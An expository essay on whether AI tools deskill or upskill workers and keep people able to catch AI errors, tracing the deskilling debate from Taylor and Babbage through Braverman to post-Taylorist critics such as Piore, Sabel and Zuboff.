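# Whether AI tools deskill or upskill workers, and whether people stay competent to oversee AI

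## What it means to lose skill, gain skill, and oversee a machine

Deskilling is the loss of skill from work, or from the people who do it, when a machine or a new way of organising the job takes over something they used to do. Upskilling is the reverse. The argument over whether new technology deskills or upskills workers goes back at least to 1911, when the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor published his case for "scientific management", under which managers would work out the best way to do each job and workers would follow it. Harry Braverman, who gave the pessimistic side its classic statement in 1974, held that management separates the planning of work (called conception) from the doing of it (called execution). The opposing view, post-Taylorism, is that modern production needs workers' judgement and that splitting planning from doing has become inefficient.

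Artificial intelligence (AI) revives that argument and adds a new problem. Radiologists review scans that software has already marked up, and programmers approve code that AI agents have written. They check this work because the machine is sometimes wrong. If working with AI erodes the knowledge they need to notice its errors, they will still review its output but won't be able to catch its mistakes.

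### Jobs, experts and newcomers

The word "deskilling" covers largely unrelated losses. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, an opinion article on medical training, define it in one sentence as a drop in the skill a task requires and in the next as the gradual erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. It helps to name these separately, because a task can become easier without the clinician's reasoning getting worse.

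Job deskilling is a change in a job that makes it demand less knowledge, judgement or discretion, whoever holds it. Taxi drivers, for example, once had to know the streets, but now a phone supplies the route. The MIT economist David Autor described the consequences in a talk at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Employment of taxi drivers rose 249% between 2000 and 2020 while their wages stagnated, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports. A driver who had learned her city in the 1990s still knew it when the software arrived, but her knowledge was worth less because the job no longer required it.

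Automation can also raise the level of skill a job requires. Proofreaders lost the spell-checking but kept the harder work of helping people write, and their wages rose as their numbers fell. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that the direction depends on whether the tasks that disappear required more or less expertise than the ones that remain. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Losing expert tasks lowers average expertise and raises employment, while losing inexpert tasks raises both average expertise and wages. Labour productivity rises in both cases, so a rise in output per worker doesn't show which kind of task was lost.

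Skill decay is a person's loss of an ability she once had because she no longer practises it. *Ontological deskilling* sets out the usual explanation for medicine, which is that a clinician who hands a task to software gets fewer chances to repeat it and learn from her mistakes, while her day shifts from doing the work to monitoring it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed radiation oncology staff through their first year with an AI system that drafts treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months staff began to make remarks such as "My intuition is rusting", and one specialist admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study used interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions with 42 professionals. It is good evidence that experts felt they were getting worse, but weak evidence that they were,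 because nobody measured their planning skill with the system off. The best-known measured case, a fall in how often Polish doctors found growths during colonoscopies without AI, is disputed.

Never-skilling is when a newcomer does not acquire an ability because a tool does the work that used to teach it. The term comes from medicine. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced it alongside mis-skilling, which means picking up a faulty habit from faulty AI output. In a small software experiment, the AI company Anthropic set 52 engineers a basic coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the assisted half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code. One quiz after one task shows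 that the assisted engineers learned less from the exercise, but not that they will go through a career without the skill, which is what never-skilling strictly means.

Output can also rise while people learn less, so a school that tracks only practice scores can miss the problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Students with access to GPT-4 scored 48% higher than the control group in mathematics practice, but 17% lower in a later exam without it.

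Never-skilling is probably the hardest of these losses to spot. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that an ability that never developed cannot deteriorate, so tests that assume it exists show no decline. The paper also acknowledges that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees.

Upskilling has a similar double meaning. It can mean that a job comes to demand more skill, as proofreading did, or that a person gains an ability that lasts when the tool is gone. A firm may well give people harder work without giving them a lasting ability, if they can only do that work with the software.

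### With the tool on and with the tool off

Assisted performance is how well a person does with the tool switched on, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does with it switched off. We can't estimate one from the other, because an assisted score depends on both the person and the machine. For example, a person who copies every answer from a tool that is always right will score 100%, whatever her own ability. Most real users fall somewhere between copying everything and ignoring the tool, and we can't tell where from the score alone.

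*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people scored higher while they had an AI coach but showed no clear advantage when they later played alone. Participants played the end of a game of Othello, in which two players compete to hold most of a board's 64 squares, with a coach that had access to the best move. They then played two similar endings alone. In the coached game they finished with 27.26 discs on average, against 21.52 for a comparison group with no coach. In the later games, the groups differed by a quarter of a disc, which is well within chance. Among the 97 coached players who completed every game, those who did better with the coach tended to do worse without it (rank correlation of −0.307).

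Two players whom the researchers picked out as extreme cases illustrate the pattern. One asked the coach where to play and then sent the message "now?" four times, in a conversation that lasted 68 seconds. This player won the coached game with 33 discs but then averaged 24 alone, below the median of 28.5. The other asked about general principles and never asked for a move. This player lost the coached game badly, with 19 discs, but then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best unassisted result in the study. Players who reasoned aloud in at least 40% of their messages beat the comparison group by 1.78 discs when playing alone. That looks like upskilling in the personal sense, but the players chose how to talk to the coach, and people who like to reason about a board may just be better at Othello.

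A score earned with AI help can also overstate what a person can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with AI hints available to some of them, then alone again. When the researchers used scores from the middle round to predict final scores, they overestimated people who had used hints and underestimated people who had not. Here again participants chose whether to ask for help; the experiment randomised only whether they were offered cheap hints, expensive hints or no hints. In the final round the three groups did not differ detectably in accuracy, but the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds a puzzle, against 92 for the group with no hints, and chance does not easily explain that gap. The cheap-hint group also improved least from the first round to the last on a combined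 measure of speed and accuracy, though chance could account for that difference.

### Detecting, diagnosing, correcting

Oversight competence is the ability to notice that an automated output is wrong, find out why, and correct it in time. It differs from both kinds of performance because the checker works with the tool on but needs knowledge that the tool did not supply. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the work into monitoring and intervening. In monitoring, an overseer picks up cues and interprets them. To intervene, she needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it.

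*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how the steps fail in practice. In it, 36 people were given programming tasks and an AI coding agent, which in some tasks delivered code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic tests. In one task, the code kept a running bill but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example that came with the task would not necessarily have revealed the defect, but a participant could detect it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. Diagnosis meant tracing the wrong balance to the refund rule, and correction meant rewriting that rule and testing again.

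Across 71 tasks of this kind, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65, but the checking produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. Participants didn't understand that evidence in five of the 35 tasks and recognised the defect in the other 30. They repaired it in 26 of those 30 and fixed two more defects by another route, for a total of 28 out of 71. The most common problem, in 30 tasks, was that participants checked the wrong thing.

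Participants' own programming skill seems to have mattered. Beginners in Python, the language of the tasks, fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny (six and seven people), so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, catching a machine's coding errors appears to draw on the ability to code, which is why skill decay and never-skilling matter for oversight. A proposal for medical students that Cottingham (2026) describes extends the worry to newcomers, who may never learn when to trust an output and when to verify it.

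The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the human checker detects. An error that the checker notices but fails to repair still counts as caught. A checker who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so judging a checker also requires knowing how many good outputs she rejects. The catch rate depends on the errors as well as the checker. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% of the time in another.

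Automation bias means following an automated system's recommendation, or missing a problem it didn't flag, despite other available evidence. For example, a doctor might drop a correct diagnosis because the software disagrees, or overlook a visible tumour that the software left unmarked. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a process are slower and worse at taking it over when it fails. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge linked this difficulty to the loss of practice that automation causes. Automation bias can affect people whose skills are intact, so a low rate of catching errors does not by itself prove that anyone has lost skill.

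### An illustration: fewer errors, worse checking

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A checker catches 70 of the errors and misses 30. Her employer then installs a better system that gets only 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. By now she is out of practice, so she catches 5 of the errors and misses 15. The number of missed errors has halved, even though her catch rate has fallen from 70% to 25%. A manager who tracks only the number of missed errors will conclude that oversight has improved.

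Now the inputs change, perhaps because a hospital starts to see a different kind of patient or a tax authority rewrites its rules. The better system makes 100 errors again on this unfamiliar material. At a catch rate of 25%, 75 of them get through, compared with 30 before.

| Illustration | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Catch rate | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, practised checker | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
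| Better AI, unpractised checker | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |
| Better AI on unfamiliar inputs, same checker | 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |

The number of errors that get through is the number the AI makes multiplied by the share the checker misses. If she misses three in four, the new arrangement does worse than the old one once the AI makes more than 40 errors per 1,000 inputs, because three quarters of 40 is 30, the number that got through before. If she could still catch 70% of errors, only 6 per 1,000 would get through on familiar inputs and 30 on unfamiliar ones. Because she lost skill, 9 more errors get through per 1,000 familiar inputs and 45 more per 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

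The example makes two simplifications. It assumes the checker still catches 25% of errors when the inputs change, although a burst of errors might make her more alert, or the material might be too unfamiliar for her to catch any. It also assumes that she got worse from lack of practice. In real data, the catch rate could fall the same way because a better AI makes fewer obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to spot. Retraining helps with lost practice but may do little about harder errors. Telling the two causes apart requires testing checkers on equally difficult errors before and after the change.

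### Does skill fall, and does the fall matter?

The dispute is over whether AI tools reduce workers' skill and whether workers stay competent to oversee AI. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person working with an AI is often more capable than before. It says the same person working alone may be less capable, but that the field evidence for this is thin and contested.

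Many skills can be lost without much harm when a machine does the work better. Grover, a physician who writes about medical education, thinks it is inefficient to insist that people do by hand what a safe, regulated system can do for them. Grover would rather ask which skills to let go and which to keep at a safe minimum. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the 1960s fears about calculators proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and shifted their emphasis to higher-order reasoning. But it also reports doubts that the comparison holds for systems that increasingly take on judgement and interpretation. Calculators also rarely need anyone to catch their mistakes. When an AI does, the harm from a checker's lost skill depends on how often the AI does badly and how much damage a single missed error causes.

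## From Taylor to Braverman: the case that technology deskills, 1911–1974

The case that technology deskills began in machine shops where workers knew far more about the work than their managers did. Frederick Taylor learned this as a young foreman at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia around 1880. He reckoned that his men had ten times his knowledge and skill, and they used it to hold output to about a third of a good day's work. Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called this "soldiering" and thought the workers had good reason for it. If an employer saw that a job could go faster, he would cut the pay per piece, and the worker would work harder for the same money. Workers could easily fool employers, who didn't know how long a job should take.

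Taylor's answer was to find out and then let management decide how workers should do each job. He thought this would give workers high wages and employers low labour costs, because output would rise by much more than pay.

### How Taylor moved planning into an office

The method starts with an observer finding ten or fifteen people who are especially good at a job, preferably in different firms. He breaks down what they do into elementary movements and times each one with a stopwatch. He then removes the wasted movements, combines the quickest ones and picks the best tool. He records the result as a set of rules, which becomes the standard way to do the job until someone finds a quicker one.

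Clerks in a planning office then write each worker an instruction card, at least a day before the job. A machinist's card gives the starting point and depth of each cut, the speed of the machine and the time the job should take. Foremen teach the workers to follow the card and make sure they do, and anyone who finishes in time earns a bonus.

In metal cutting, this moved a good deal of judgement off the shop floor. Machinists had relied on experience to choose how fast to run their machines. Taylor's team found that the right speed depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool, and they spent 26 years and at least 30,000 experiments turning these into formulae. Solving one problem with the formulae took a good mathematician two to six hours. Taylor's colleague Carl Barth then built a slide rule that gave the answer in under half a minute to someone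 who knew no mathematics. In one demonstration, the new method finished parts two and a half to nine times as fast as a mechanic who had run the same machine for at least ten years. Some of that gain came from new pulleys and better tools, so it doesn't measure the value of planning alone.

Taylor's most famous example, the loading of pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel Company, is weaker evidence about skill. He reported that a labourer he called Schmidt went from loading 12.5 tons a day to 47.5 while his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85, which cut the labour cost of a ton from about 9 cents to about 4. The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni later found that Taylor had embellished the story. Even in Taylor's version, carrying iron up a plank required little craft knowledge to begin with, so the changes were mostly in how hard Schmidt worked and when he rested.

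The Bethlehem machine shop is a better case. In *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly all the machines were run by men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper. By the time he left Bethlehem, about 95% of the men on bonus pay who ran the roughing machines, which cut a part to its approximate shape, had been trained up from labourers, as had about 25% of those on the finishing machines. The men trained up this way earned more than labourers but less than skilled machinists.

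This deliberately deskilled the job, but it may also have taught the labourers something. Taylor compared them with surgeons, who also learn each step in detail from experienced people, and said that labourers moved up to simple machine work while the best machinists became foremen and teachers. His figures don't show whether the labourers learned a trade or only learned to follow a card. To find out, he would have had to test them without the card.

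### The Babbage principle

The saving from cheaper men follows from an argument the English mathematician Charles Babbage made in 1832 in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. Adam Smith had explained that dividing up a job makes people faster because they become more dexterous, lose less time switching tasks and think of better tools. Babbage added that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each part needs.

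Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a craftsman at 30 an hour and eight could be done by an unskilled worker at 12. If the craftsman does it all, the labor costs 300. If the employer divides the job, the skilled part costs 60 and the rest costs 96, or 156 in total. The employer saves 48% even if nobody works any faster. The craftsman can now do the skilled part of five jobs in the time one job used to take, and whoever does the other eight hours gets no practice at the skilled part. Any costs added by dividing the work, such as planners' wages or mistakes made when work passes from one person to another, reduce the saving of 144.

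Babbage's own example was pin-making, in which ten people made a pound of pins for just under 13 pence. Their daily pay ranged from 4½ pence for a boy to 6 shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the pins. Babbage calculated that the labour would cost about 46 pence if the best-paid man did everything at the same speed. He treated pay as a measure of skill, which is doubtful because most of the poorly paid workers were women and children. Andrew Ure, another early writer on factories, openly said that manufacturers tended to cut costs by replacing men with women and children, or trained artisans with ordinary labourers, according to P2P Foundation's *Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*.

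Babbage thought the principle applied equally to mental work. His example was a set of mathematical tables that the French government ordered after the Revolution. The project separated planning from execution, as a factory with a planning office does. A few mathematicians chose the formulae, a second small group turned them into sums, and 60 to 80 people, most of whom knew only how to add and subtract, did the sums.

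### Would automation give the skill back?

After the Second World War, many writers expected automation to reverse the trend by taking over the repetitive work and leaving people with the responsible part. The best-known statement of this view is *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), in which the sociologist Robert Blauner compared four American industries. He found that printers, who still practised a craft, had the most control over their work. Textile workers, who minded machines, had less, and car workers on the assembly line had the least. In chemical plants, where operators monitored a continuous process, he thought workers had regained much of the lost control and sense of purpose.

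Blauner relied heavily on a 1947 survey of about 3,000 factory workers and his own interviews at a chemical plant. But chemical plants also tended to offer steadier employment and more freedom to move around, so their workers might have been happier whatever the machines did to their skills. Because Blauner compared different industries, he also couldn't see what happened to a job when its plant automated.

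For *Automation and Management* (1958), James Bright of Harvard Business School studied thirteen plants with machinery that was advanced for its time. He ranked machinery on a scale of 17 levels, from the bare hand at level 1 to a machine at level 17 that anticipates what is needed and adjusts itself. He then judged how each level affected a dozen things a worker might contribute, such as dexterity, experience, education and decision-making.

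| Bright's levels | What the machinery does | Skill needed from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Nothing, or powers a tool that the worker controls | Rises |
| 5–8 | Runs through a fixed cycle or programme | Some kinds still rise, but the total starts to fall |
| 9–11 | Measures the work and signals or records the result | Mostly falls |
| 12–17 | Changes its own action in response to what it measures | Falls steeply, in some respects to nothing |

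As machines become more automatic, the skill their operators need first rises and then falls. A power tool requires more skill than a hand tool because the user has to control something faster and more dangerous. Once the machine controls itself, her knowledge of how to control it is no longer useful. Bright had expected automation to upgrade the workforce, and managers often told him that it had, but he saw more evidence that it had reduced the skill operators needed. Some plants did need better-trained maintenance workers, especially electricians.

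The hump summarizes what Bright saw, and he had no tests of what the operators knew. Still, it helps explain how Blauner could be right about chemical workers even if automation hadn't made them more skilled. Bright thought an operator's responsibility could rise even as her skill fell, because a mistake on an expensive automated line costs more.

### Braverman's argument

Harry Braverman trained as a coppersmith, spent years in shipyards and steel fabrication, and later helped run two publishing houses. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he combined the work of Taylor, Babbage and Bright into a single argument about capitalism.

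Braverman's argument starts from the employment contract. An employer buys a worker's time and ability to work, but this doesn't guarantee any particular amount of work, so he has to get the work out of her once she arrives. That is difficult if she understands the job and he doesn't, as Taylor found at Midvale. Employers therefore have a reason to acquire the knowledge themselves, and Braverman thought Taylor had described how to do it with unusual frankness. Managers gather what the workers know, move the planning, or conception, of the work into the office, and then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of its execution on the shop floor.

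The Babbage principle adds a second reason, because once managers have separated out the planning, they can hire lower-paid workers for the rest. Braverman thought that dividing the work had stripped most workers of skill in the first place, so he called it mythology when defenders of the practice said it saved scarce skills for the tasks that needed them.

Braverman's next premise was that employers choose machines controlled by someone in an office, even though machines can also be built for their users to control. He drew on Bright, who had no socialist agenda and whose hump-shaped curve seemed to show that the further a firm mechanised, the less skill it needed from its operators. Braverman thought that people who expected automation to raise skill had looked only at the rising part of the curve.

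Braverman concluded that capitalism "systematically destroys all-around skills where they exist", as quoted in Links' *The raw material of exploitation*. He accepted that it also creates new skills and occupations to suit its needs. If engineers and managers knew more than any craftsman had, the average level of skill could rise while most workers lost theirs. He thought a higher average would be no comfort to the people at the bottom.

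Braverman also distrusted official statistics that seemed to show workers becoming more skilled. The US census classified machine operators as "semi-skilled", above labourers, though many learned the job in a few weeks. A farm labourer who moved to a factory therefore counted as more skilled, even though he might have known how to handle animals, mend equipment and judge the weather.

Braverman thought it both inevitable and necessary that science would replace tradition in production. He objected to the use that owners made of it, and he rejected technological determinism, the view that machines dictate how a society organises work. The Soviet Union was a problem for this position because it had abolished private owners, yet its factories divided work in much the same way. This suggests that modern industry might need the division whoever is in charge. Braverman replied that the Soviets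 had copied it. They were desperate to catch up with richer countries, so Lenin had urged them to study Taylor. That explains why Soviet factories divided work as they did, but it doesn't show that a different kind of factory would have worked as well.

### The office as a factory

Most American workers in 1974 did not work in factories, so the deskilling argument had to cover offices too. Coombs, in *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, lists the apparent fall in manufacturing's share of the American working class among the things Braverman set out to explain. Braverman's chapter on clerical workers argues that office work changed in the same way as machine-shop work. A mid-nineteenth-century clerk might keep the books, write the letters and know the whole business, and was closer to a junior manager than to a labourer. As offices grew, employers split the work among typists, filing clerks and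 machine operators, and gave the planning to a few people above them.

Braverman's best evidence is a set of time standards that American office managers drew up for clerical work, in the style of Taylor. They allowed 0.04 minutes to open and close a file drawer and 0.009 minutes to turn in a swivel chair. He also noted that by 1971 full-time clerical workers were paid less than the main groups of manual workers. He had designed some of these office routines himself as a publishing executive and had twice been through a change to computers.

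The time standards show that managers wanted to run offices this way, but not how many offices did so or how many clerks lost skill as a result. Clerical workers made up 0.6% of the American workforce in 1870 and almost 18% in 1970. Comparing clerks in those two years means comparing a small elite with 14 million people, most of whom would never have had the older kind of job. The typical clerk's job could have become much simpler just because firms added millions of routine ones.

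### A test case: who programs the machine tool?

If Braverman was right, we should find cases where engineers had a choice of machines and employers favoured the one that took control away from workers. The historian David Noble thought the automation of machine tools was such a case, and he described it most fully in *Forces of Production* (1984).

In the late 1940s, engineers had two ways to automate a lathe or milling machine. With record-playback, which General Electric developed, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements on tape, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. This method stored the machinist's skill and still needed him for each new part. With numerical control, a programmer converted a drawing of the part into numbers and coded them on punched tape. An office could then write the instructions without the machinist, much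 as Taylor's planners had written their cards.

Numerical control won out over record-playback, but Noble denied that this was because it was cheaper or better for ordinary work. The US Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop it and later paid to install more than a hundred machines in aircraft factories. The early equipment was too expensive and difficult to program for most small shops. Noble found that managers liked the idea of taking decisions away from machinists and that record-playback got little backing by comparison.

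Part of this has a simpler explanation. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, some of which a machinist would have struggled to cut accurately by hand even once, so record-playback was little help with those. Noble acknowledges the military's needs and engineers' enthusiasm for a mathematically elegant system, but he gives the desire for control more weight than his evidence requires. He makes a good case that the choice was not purely technical, but it is harder to say how much of it came from wanting to control workers.

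The machines also needed skilled operators. Tools wore down, castings varied and programmers made mistakes, so an operator had to notice when a cut was going wrong and slow or stop the machine. Noble reports that managers who had bought the machines to depend less on machinists often found that they still depended on the machinists. This supports Braverman's account of what managers wanted but casts some doubt on whether they could get it.

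### The first objections

Critics soon said that Braverman had idealised the craftsman. He had already answered this charge in his introduction, where he admitted that he had enjoyed his trade but said that among craftsmen he had always been "a modernizer". He wrote that he felt "nostalgia for an age that has not yet come into being", in which workers would master both their craft and the science behind it. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) defends him on the same grounds, while noting that many sociologists of labour dismissed the book.

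This addresses Braverman's motives, but not the rest of the objection. Craftsmen were a minority of nineteenth-century workers, and the skilled trades largely shut out women and non-white workers. Comparing everyone else with a coppersmith therefore shows a decline in skill that most families never experienced, because their grandparents were servants, farmhands or labourers. Surveys are needed to determine whether the typical job got simpler, and researchers didn't begin to test the thesis properly that way until later.

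Another complaint was that workers in the book hardly ever fight back, though they often fought Taylor. His men at Midvale broke their machines and blamed the foreman for driving them too hard, and the struggle lasted about three years before output rose substantially. In 1911 workers at the government's Watertown Arsenal walked out over his system, and Congress later banned stopwatches and bonus pay in government workshops. Braverman deliberately left most of this out because he wanted to describe what was happening to work before asking what workers thought about it. In 1976 he told critics that an interest in class consciousness had led him to the subject.

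That is a fair defence of the book's scope, but it weakens the prediction. If a strike or a law can stop managers from redesigning a job, knowing what managers want isn't enough to predict what will happen. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, notes that many critics accepted that capitalism pushes towards deskilling but thought that local conditions, including the balance of power between workers and employers, could limit it. Others denied that there was any single trend, because employers can choose among several ways of designing a job.

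Adler went further and argued that Braverman may have misread Marx. In a passage of *Capital* that both men discuss, Marx says that modern industry needs "fully developed" individuals who can do many kinds of work. Braverman took this to mean that capitalism blocks such people from developing and that society must replace it. Adler thinks Marx may have expected workers' skills to grow under capitalism, with deskilling as a local and temporary effect. He notes that Marx then mentions technical and vocational schools, which industry was already encouraging in the 1860s. But Marx also thought those schools were inadequate, which weakens the passage's support for Adler's reading. In any case, Marx's expectations have little bearing on what happened to typists a century later.

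The most damaging objection was that Braverman often wrote as though managers wanted control above all, when firms are in business to make money. If workers who plan their own jobs produce more, a profit-seeking employer should let them. Braverman's defenders can reply that he always treated control as a means for employers to turn the time they have paid for into output. Dividing the work also lowers the wage bill, as the Babbage principle shows.

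This is a good reply wherever wages are the main cost and mistakes are cheap to fix. In the ten-hour job above, the employer saves 144 by dividing the work. Suppose, though, that the unskilled worker misses one fault in every ten jobs that the craftsman would have noticed, and each fault costs 2,000 to put right. That adds an average of 200 to the cost of each job, which is more than the 144 saved, so the employer would do better to keep the craftsman. Later critics writing about flexible specialisation, and Shoshana Zuboff in her work on computerised workplaces, argued that modern production was becoming more like this second case, in which mistakes are expensive.

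Braverman still has defenders, who have extended his argument well beyond the factory. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026) presents essays that apply it to care work, universities and British factual television, where producers describe losing control over programmes they once shaped from start to finish. One contributor, Satomi Mikamoto, uses examples from Japanese food manufacturing to ask what happens when AI software takes over production planning. Taylor gave that work to managers, so if software now does it, the separation of conception from execution could take away the managers' own part of the job.

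## The reply that production needs judgement, 1979–1993

The main reply to Braverman was that employers harm their own production when they take judgement away from their workers. This post-Taylorist claim starts from three observations. Written instructions never cover every case, which is why workers can nearly stop a railway or a factory by "working to rule", or doing only what the rules say. Automated plants fail in ways their designers didn't foresee. And a firm that often changes its products has to keep writing new instructions, so it saves time if its workers can manage without them.

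None of this shows that workers will keep their skill, because an engineer or a supervisor could handle the unusual cases instead. The argument works only if machine operators can handle them sooner or more cheaply, and if their employer gives them the training and authority to do so. Some of the studies behind the claim show that production suffers without workers' judgement, some that employers profit from using it, and some only that a firm can organise work this way and stay in business.

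### Discretion on the shop floor

The economist Andrew Friedman thought Braverman had treated one way of managing people as the only way. In *Industry and Labour* (1977), he called close supervision and detailed instructions "direct control". The alternative was "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers some freedom and status and rely on them to adapt to new situations in the firm's interest. Much of his evidence came from Coventry's car industry, where labour was scarce and well organised after the Second World War. The Standard Motor Company let large gangs of workers divide the work among themselves and paid them a group bonus. As competition grew, managers in the industry tried to take that control back.

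In *Managerial Strategies, Activities, Techniques and Technology*, Friedman later summed up his view that managers change strategy when their markets change, or when workers' resistance changes in form or strength. On this account, the Coventry gangs kept their autonomy because they were strong and demand was high. Their case shows that a mass producer could let its workers organise their own work for years, but it doesn't show that making cars required this.

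Michael Burawoy studied discretion while running machines in an engine plant near Chicago for ten months in 1974 and 1975, and described the work in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Pay depended partly on output. Operators called reaching 125% of the standard rate "making out", and treated it as a game. They avoided handing in more than 140%, because managers might then cut the rate, and saved any surplus for a bad day. To make out, an operator had to know which jobs had generous rates, how far he could push a machine, and how to stay on good terms with the people who brought his tools and materials.

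Burawoy wanted to know why people worked so hard for an employer. He concluded that the game of beating the rate drew them in, and that by playing it they accepted its rules. He found plenty of judgement in a job that Braverman would have called deskilled, and managers tolerated that judgement because it got engines made. But the operators were deciding how to beat the rate, and had no say in what the plant made or how engineers had divided up the work, so the study gives no reason to think the job had become more skilled. According to Jaros, in *Skill Dynamics, Global Capitalism, and Labour Process Theories of Work*, the study also helped turn researchers' attention from skill to power and resistance.

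### When products change too fast

Michael Piore and Charles Sabel wrote about whole industries in *The Second Industrial Divide* (1984). They describe mass production as a way to cut costs by replacing craft skill with machines. A more specialised machine works faster, and its operator needs to know less. But the machine pays for itself only if the firm can sell enough of the one product it makes.

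Suppose a specialised machine costs 100,000 for each new product plus 2 per unit. A general-purpose machine with a skilled operator costs 4,000 to set up for each new product plus 6 per unit. If the product sells 50,000 units before customers want something else, the specialised machine is cheaper, at 200,000 against 304,000. If it sells only 10,000, the general-purpose machine with its skilled operator is cheaper, at 64,000 against 120,000. The two methods cost the same at 24,000 units. Piore and Sabel thought that the strikes, oil shocks and inflation of the 1970s had shown how poorly mass production worked when demand was unstable.

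Their alternative was "flexible specialisation". New Learning Online's *After Fordism* reproduces a definition with three parts: multi-use equipment, skilled workers, and an industrial community that restricts competition to forms that favour innovation. Without those restrictions, a firm could get ahead by paying its workers less instead of designing better products.

Piore and Sabel's favourite example was the network of small firms in Emilia-Romagna, the Italian region around Bologna. Phenomenal World's *Brave New World* (2024), which looks back on their book after forty years, describes how firms often swapped the roles of main contractor and subcontractor, and workers moved to wherever their skills were in demand. The region reliably produced new designs for shoes, tiles and clothing.

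This is good evidence that skilled workers in small firms could make a living in trades where fashions change, but weaker evidence that short production runs need skill on the shop floor. A numerically controlled machine tool is also multi-use, and an office can send it a new program whenever the product changes. In the example above, the employer needs somebody who can set up the general-purpose machine for 4,000, but that person doesn't have to be its operator.

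In 1970 Horst Kern and Michael Schumann concluded that automation was splitting German factory workers into a skilled minority and a majority doing routine work. They went back to car, machine-tool and chemical plants in the early 1980s. *Das Ende der Arbeitsteilung?* ("The End of the Division of Labour?", 1984) reported that managers in the most automated parts of these plants were combining jobs they had once kept apart, so that one person watched the equipment, checked quality and did some of the repairs.

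The employers Kern and Schumann studied expected to profit from skill on the shop floor. When an expensive automated line stops, output is lost every minute until a specialist arrives, so it helps if the person standing next to it knows how it works. Skilled workers were also unusually easy to hire in West Germany, where many had completed a full apprenticeship. But Kern and Schumann thought that only a minority would benefit, and that older and unskilled workers, people in declining industries such as shipbuilding, and the unemployed were likely to lose out.

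### Machines that fail unexpectedly

Failure is central to Larry Hirschhorn's argument in *Beyond Mechanization*, also published in 1984. According to Penguin Random House's summary, he argues that computerised production systems can fail in unexpected ways, so workers have to become generalists who can diagnose open-ended problems, which blurs the line between managing and working.

Hirschhorn's conclusion seems to contradict James Bright, who found in the 1950s that operators needed the least skill when machines adjusted themselves. But the two may have been describing different hours of the same job, with Bright's conclusion applying to ordinary shifts and Hirschhorn's to shifts when something breaks. A machine that corrects itself handles every situation its designers anticipated, so its operator has little to do during those hours. She has to handle the situations they didn't anticipate,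 which may be harder than anything she did before.

In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Other readings suggested that there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Production needed the operators' judgement at that moment, but their training and instruments had not prepared them for this combination of signals. Lisanne Bainbridge made a related argument about operators in 1983.

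Shoshana Zuboff asked what computers do to an operator's understanding on ordinary days as well. She spent five years on the research for *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), some of it in pulp and paper mills that were moving their operators from the factory floor into control rooms. Operators who had judged the pulp partly by its look, feel and smell now had to work out what was happening in the plant from numbers on a screen. Zuboff called the old abilities "action-centred" skills and the new ones "intellective" skills.

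Woudhuysen's *I wouldn't bank on IT* describes a "crisis of trust" in the mills, where operators wondered what the symbols on their screens meant and whether pressing a button had done anything. They used closed-circuit television to watch the floors they had once walked, and taught themselves to picture the equipment behind the numbers. They could draw on years of physical experience to do this, and a newcomer who had only ever seen the screen would have had much less to draw on.

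Zuboff's best-known idea is that computers can both automate work and "informate" it. Automating replaces a person's effort with a machine's, as earlier technology did. But a computer also records what it does, which produces information about the process, and Zuboff called this "informating". If a mill installs a system that only controls how much bleach goes into the pulp, the operator has less to do. If the system also shows her how each setting affects cost and quality, she can learn things about the process that nobody in the mill knew before.

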